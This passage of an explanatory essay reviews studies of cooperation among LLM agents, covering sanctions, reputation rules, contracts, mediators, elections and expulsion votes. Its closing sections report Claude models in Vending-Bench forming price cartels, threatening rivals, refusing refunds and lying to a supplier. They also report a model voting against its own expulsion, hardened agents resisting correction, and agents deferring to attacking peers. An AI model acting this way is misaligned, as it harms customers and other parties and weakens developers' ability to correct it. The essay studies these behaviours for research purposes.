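| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |

The o1-mini agents usually chose the group without sanctions and contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of cases. One explained that nothing in that group enforced cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. In contrast, o3-mini at medium effort, also a reasoning model, always joined the group with sanctions, though it contributed only about half its tokens. Each group's fund paid only its own members, so by avoiding sanctions the o1-mini agents also gave up the chance to exploit the other group.

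Llama and GPT-4o agents cooperated with little punishment, but none of them met a free-rider. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether models that prefer rewards understand deterrence. These agents may be unconditional cooperators, and only a test with a selfish newcomer could show whether they would punish one. *When Transparency Backfires* tested groups with a scripted free-rider, and the power to punish did not fully protect them.

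### Reputation

An agent can also sanction a defector by refusing to help it, which saves the agent the payoff it would have given up by helping. Biologists call the resulting cooperation indirect reciprocity. One agent, the donor, can give up a small payoff to give another a larger benefit. The two may never meet again, but others observe the donor and treat it accordingly.

Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to help another agent, which gains 5. An agent that refuses saves 1 point, but loses 5 if the next potential helper knows about the refusal and refuses in turn. Refusing therefore benefits the agent only if the chance of this is below one in five. Unlike tit-for-tat, reputation can also deter a defector that leaves each partner after one round, provided the defector cannot open a new account.

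It is hard to decide how to judge an agent that refuses to help someone with a bad reputation. If observers treat every refusal as bad, an agent that shuns a defector damages its own reputation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares several rules for judging donors, the agents who choose whether to help. Under all of them, helping a recipient with a good reputation counts as good and refusing counts as bad. The table shows how each rule judges a donor when the recipient has a bad reputation, and how often a simulated population cooperated under that rule.

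| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

These populations included agents that always defected, always cooperated, or helped only those in good standing. Agents tended to copy strategies that earned more. The figures therefore reflect some pressure from defectors, but the agents followed simple strategies, and language models supplied only the rules for judging them. Pires and colleagues designed the study to find out how people would fare if they relied on models' judgements.

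One study tested 21 models on 43,200 examples of someone helping or refusing to help. Almost all the models gave the same judgments when the recipient had a good reputation. When the recipient had a bad reputation, most models approved of donors who helped but differed from one another on donors who refused, which placed them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer versions generally moved towards simple standing, which sustains more cooperation. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

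Stern judging works well only if everyone agrees on who is good. Suppose Ana thinks Carl is bad and Ben thinks Carl is good. When Ana refuses to help Carl, she believes she is doing the right thing, but Ben thinks she has turned away a good person and now judges her to be bad. Anyone who then helps Ana will look good to some observers and bad to Ben. One mistaken judgement can spread this way until agents refuse to help many who did nothing wrong.

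When Pires and colleagues let individuals keep private opinions, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, cooperation remained moderate. Image scoring is more robust because observers who see the same act judge it the same way, whatever they think of the recipient. A marketplace with one shared record could therefore use a stricter rule than a network of agents that each keep their own.

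A shared record still depends on consistent judgments. GPT-4o's rule resembled simple standing but produced little cooperation, because the model sometimes approved of donors who refused to help good recipients. Most models' verdicts also varied with the apparent gender and cultural background of the people in the examples, and even more with the setting. Telling models to maximize cooperation pushed them towards image scoring, although two of the other rules sustain more cooperation when reputations are public.

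### Making cooperation pay

Other mechanisms change the game so that a selfish agent does best by cooperating. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that open platforms need such mechanisms because their designers don't control the agents' goals. Instructing agents to be considerate works only if every user or developer chooses to do it, and the practice may not last if users keep switching to agents that earn more. A designer can avoid both problems by making cooperation profitable, because the agents then don't need to care about each other.

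If this works, it makes a cooperative norm much more like a convention, so a payoff-maximizing entrant would have no reason to break it.

A contract can make cooperation the better choice by requiring defectors to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde's team used, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points, cooperating yields 2 points and defecting yields 1, whether the other player cooperates or defects. Any payment above 1 point is enough to make cooperating better in both cases.

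A mediator is a third party that plays for those who delegate to it, following a plan everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate get 2 points each. An entrant that defects without delegating gets 1, and its delegating partner also gets 1 instead of 0. Delegating is never worse than defecting directly, and it is better when the partner delegates too.

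Mediators are less effective in larger groups. In a three-player public goods game from the same study, full cooperation gives each player 1.5 points. If one player doesn't use the mediator and defects, while the mediator keeps cooperating for the other two, the defector gets 2 points and the others get 1 each. The mediator can instead defect for both, leaving all three with 1. The same choice arose with the strict and tolerant strategies of Willis and colleagues in anonymous groups of 64. A contract avoids this choice by charging only the defector, but someone must be able to identify the defector and collect the payment.

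### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. It proves that each of the four can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to a stable outcome of the original game, if repeated interactions are likely enough to continue. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes full cooperation. But everyone defecting also remains stable, so the proof does not show which outcome agents will reach.

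Six models played four games in every combination: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense. The prompts told every agent to maximize its own points. Repeated interactions had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and agents saw the last three rounds.

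In the contract and mediator versions, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on which to use. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which more successful models became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, where partners changed every round.

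| Mechanism | Models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's history and its past partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. These included two models not using extended reasoning, so reasoning alone does not explain the selfish behaviour that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Their instructions probably matter too, because they did not give the agents a goal.

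Selection favoured cooperation when a mechanism was in place but removed cooperators otherwise. This is the most encouraging result for protecting a population, because a user who copied the highest earner would get an agent that cooperates. However, the simulation mostly removed agents that used the mechanisms badly. For example, GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but chose randomly instead, in order to stay unpredictable.

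The weak results for reputation are surprising, since online marketplaces rely on it. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. This would reward defectors for opening new accounts wherever agents can do so in seconds. Agents were also unsure how to interpret other agents' histories. Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier for models to understand, and that the reputation systems may have failed partly because agents had no shared rule for interpreting the records. The rules that Pires and colleagues compared would be natural candidates for such a shared rule.

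Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, although it did better once the weaker models became rare. An agent built to exploit others might learn to propose contracts that look fair but favour its own principal.

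These experiments tested payoff-maximizing agents, since the prompts told all the agents to be selfish. No agent had been trained to exploit the others or hijacked by an attacker. A hijacked agent might break a contract whatever the penalty, and its user would have to pay it. Tewolde says tests with deceptive and exploitative opponents are under way.

An agent that cooperates only out of self-interest will stop cooperating in situations the mechanism doesn't cover. The same models that cooperated under contracts defected almost every time without them, whereas a norm-following agent might still cooperate. Contracts therefore seem more useful as a supplement to norms than as a replacement for them.

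Tewolde also describes experiments that gave agents a score for how similar they were to their partners. Cooperation generally rose with the score, even when it was arbitrary. An entrant that could fake a high score would have a version of the secret handshake that also drew cooperation from residents.

### Electing a leader

Groups of agents can also try to govern themselves. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to the GovSim lake. In most runs, eight agents shared the lake for up to six cycles. Four ran as candidates and each wrote a policy, and the others voted. The winning policy guided the group, though each agent still chose its catch in private.

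The study deliberately included selfish agents. Individualistic candidates cared mainly about their own catch, and competitive ones also wanted the others to do badly. Prosocial candidates tried to maximize the group's catch, and altruistic ones did so even at their own expense. The table shows how often the lake lasted all six cycles in ten runs per condition with GPT-4o agents.

| Group | Agents told to be honest | Agents allowed to deceive |
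|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | 0% |
| Elected leader, one candidate of each type | 50% | 60% |
| Elected leader, three selfish candidates and one prosocial | 50% | 10% |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 90% | 70% |
| Permanent competitive leader | 0% | 0% |

Voters usually preferred candidates who wanted to preserve the lake, and competitive candidates often received no votes. Across all models and conditions, groups with elections lasted more than twice as long as groups without leaders. Some of this difference may come from the candidates rather than the elections, because groups without leaders contained only neutral agents, while groups with elections always included at least one agent committed to the group's welfare.

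Elections kept selfish agents out of office but did not stop them from overfishing. In the honest groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive agent caught 11.5 units per cycle and the prosocial agent caught 4.7. Users who compared these catches would have a reason to copy the competitive agent. Elections also gave much less protection when three selfish candidates could lie.

### Writing rules and expelling members

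In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents voted on a shared rule in each round instead of electing a leader. They could also pay to punish each other and see how well their peers were doing. Some populations started with selfish principles, some with altruistic ones, and some with a mixture. Populations with neither the vote nor information about successful peers survived for an average of 16 out of 50 possible rounds.

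Voting alone worked particularly well for populations that started out selfish, which lasted 38 rounds. With voting alone, these populations sometimes did better than those that could also learn from successful peers, perhaps because agents imitated peers who had made short-term gains by overfishing. The researchers did not test the language-model agents without punishment. In simulations with simple rule-based agents, cooperation collapsed quickly once the researchers switched punishment off.

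These selfish populations had no cooperative norm for an entrant to break. The results suggest that a shared rule can restrain agents that start with selfish principles. They are not evidence that an established population could control a newcomer that ignores the vote.

A group can enforce its rules more firmly by expelling offenders, which denies them the benefits of cooperation. The orchard experiment of Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not allow this. If the residents of a GovSim lake could expel a greedy agent after its first large catch, the agent would lose its share of all later catches. The threat of expulsion might therefore deter a payoff-maximizing agent, and expulsion itself would also stop a hijacked one.

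*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested whether agents would use this power. Five agents shared a lake and wrote laws as short computer programs. The software tested each law and showed the agents its immediate effects. If a majority approved the law, the software enforced it in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or permanently remove an agent.

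When fish were plentiful, law-making raised the share of groups that survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. Law-making hardly helped when the lake could no longer feed all five members of a group.

The agents proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Laws that would immediately remove a named member made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of limits on catches. In a controlled comparison, agents approved the same expulsion law in 8% of votes when the preview named the victim, and in 55% when the removal would happen later.

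These agents were deciding whether to sacrifice an innocent member so that the rest could eat. They might be much more willing to expel a cheat, so the low approval rate does not show that exclusion would fail against an entrant. It does suggest that a group should agree on its grounds for expulsion before anyone breaks the rules. Members can then vote on a general rule, such as removing anyone who exceeds a limit twice, without voting against a particular member.

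The same result suggests that a manipulated agent could propose a law whose conditions will later remove an honest member, and that the others might approve it because the preview shows no victim. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference in approval, even though most described the removal correctly. The constitution a researcher used to control Ash had a similar weakness, because Ash went along with rules added after it had accepted the document.

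An entrant with a vote can also defend itself. The model Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when they removed someone else and 3% of the time when they removed itself. Giving one agent the power to enact laws without a vote removed this obstacle, but only 15% of those groups survived the severe shortage without starvation. The power to expel would be even more dangerous if a selfish agent held it.

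### The cost of hardening an agent

Developers can also train agents to resist exploitation, so they need less protection from the group, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this training can make the agents more exploitative.

The evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI security company Andon Labs in which agents run competing vending machines at the same location. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Anderson reports that Claude also threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed such behaviour to training in business skills and training in resisting adversarial agents. It left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson says the behaviour disappeared.

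Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. The testers found none of the deception or attempts to gain power that they had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models in the single-player version of the simulation. An Anthropic customer who chose agents by profit alone would therefore have had a reason to keep an older, less honest model.

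Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the behaviour came from training to resist adversaries and how much from training to make money. Opus 4.8 may also have differed from earlier models in other ways. Still, the two skills plausibly overlap. An agent that practises against liars learns to expect deception and sees how it works. If its training rewards only the final profit, it may learn to deceive honest partners too.

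The behaviour later returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms for sustaining cooperation could also help agents collude. Sellers in a cartel cooperate at their customers' expense. A contract that fines any seller for cutting prices works the same way as one that fines an agent for overusing a shared service. Designers therefore need to consider how an agreement affects people outside it, as well as whether the agents keep it.

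Another risk, according to Anderson, is that agents trained to resist outside pressure may hold on to their current goals so firmly that their developers find them harder to correct. Training for cooperation can instead make agents too deferential. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to their peers, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face.
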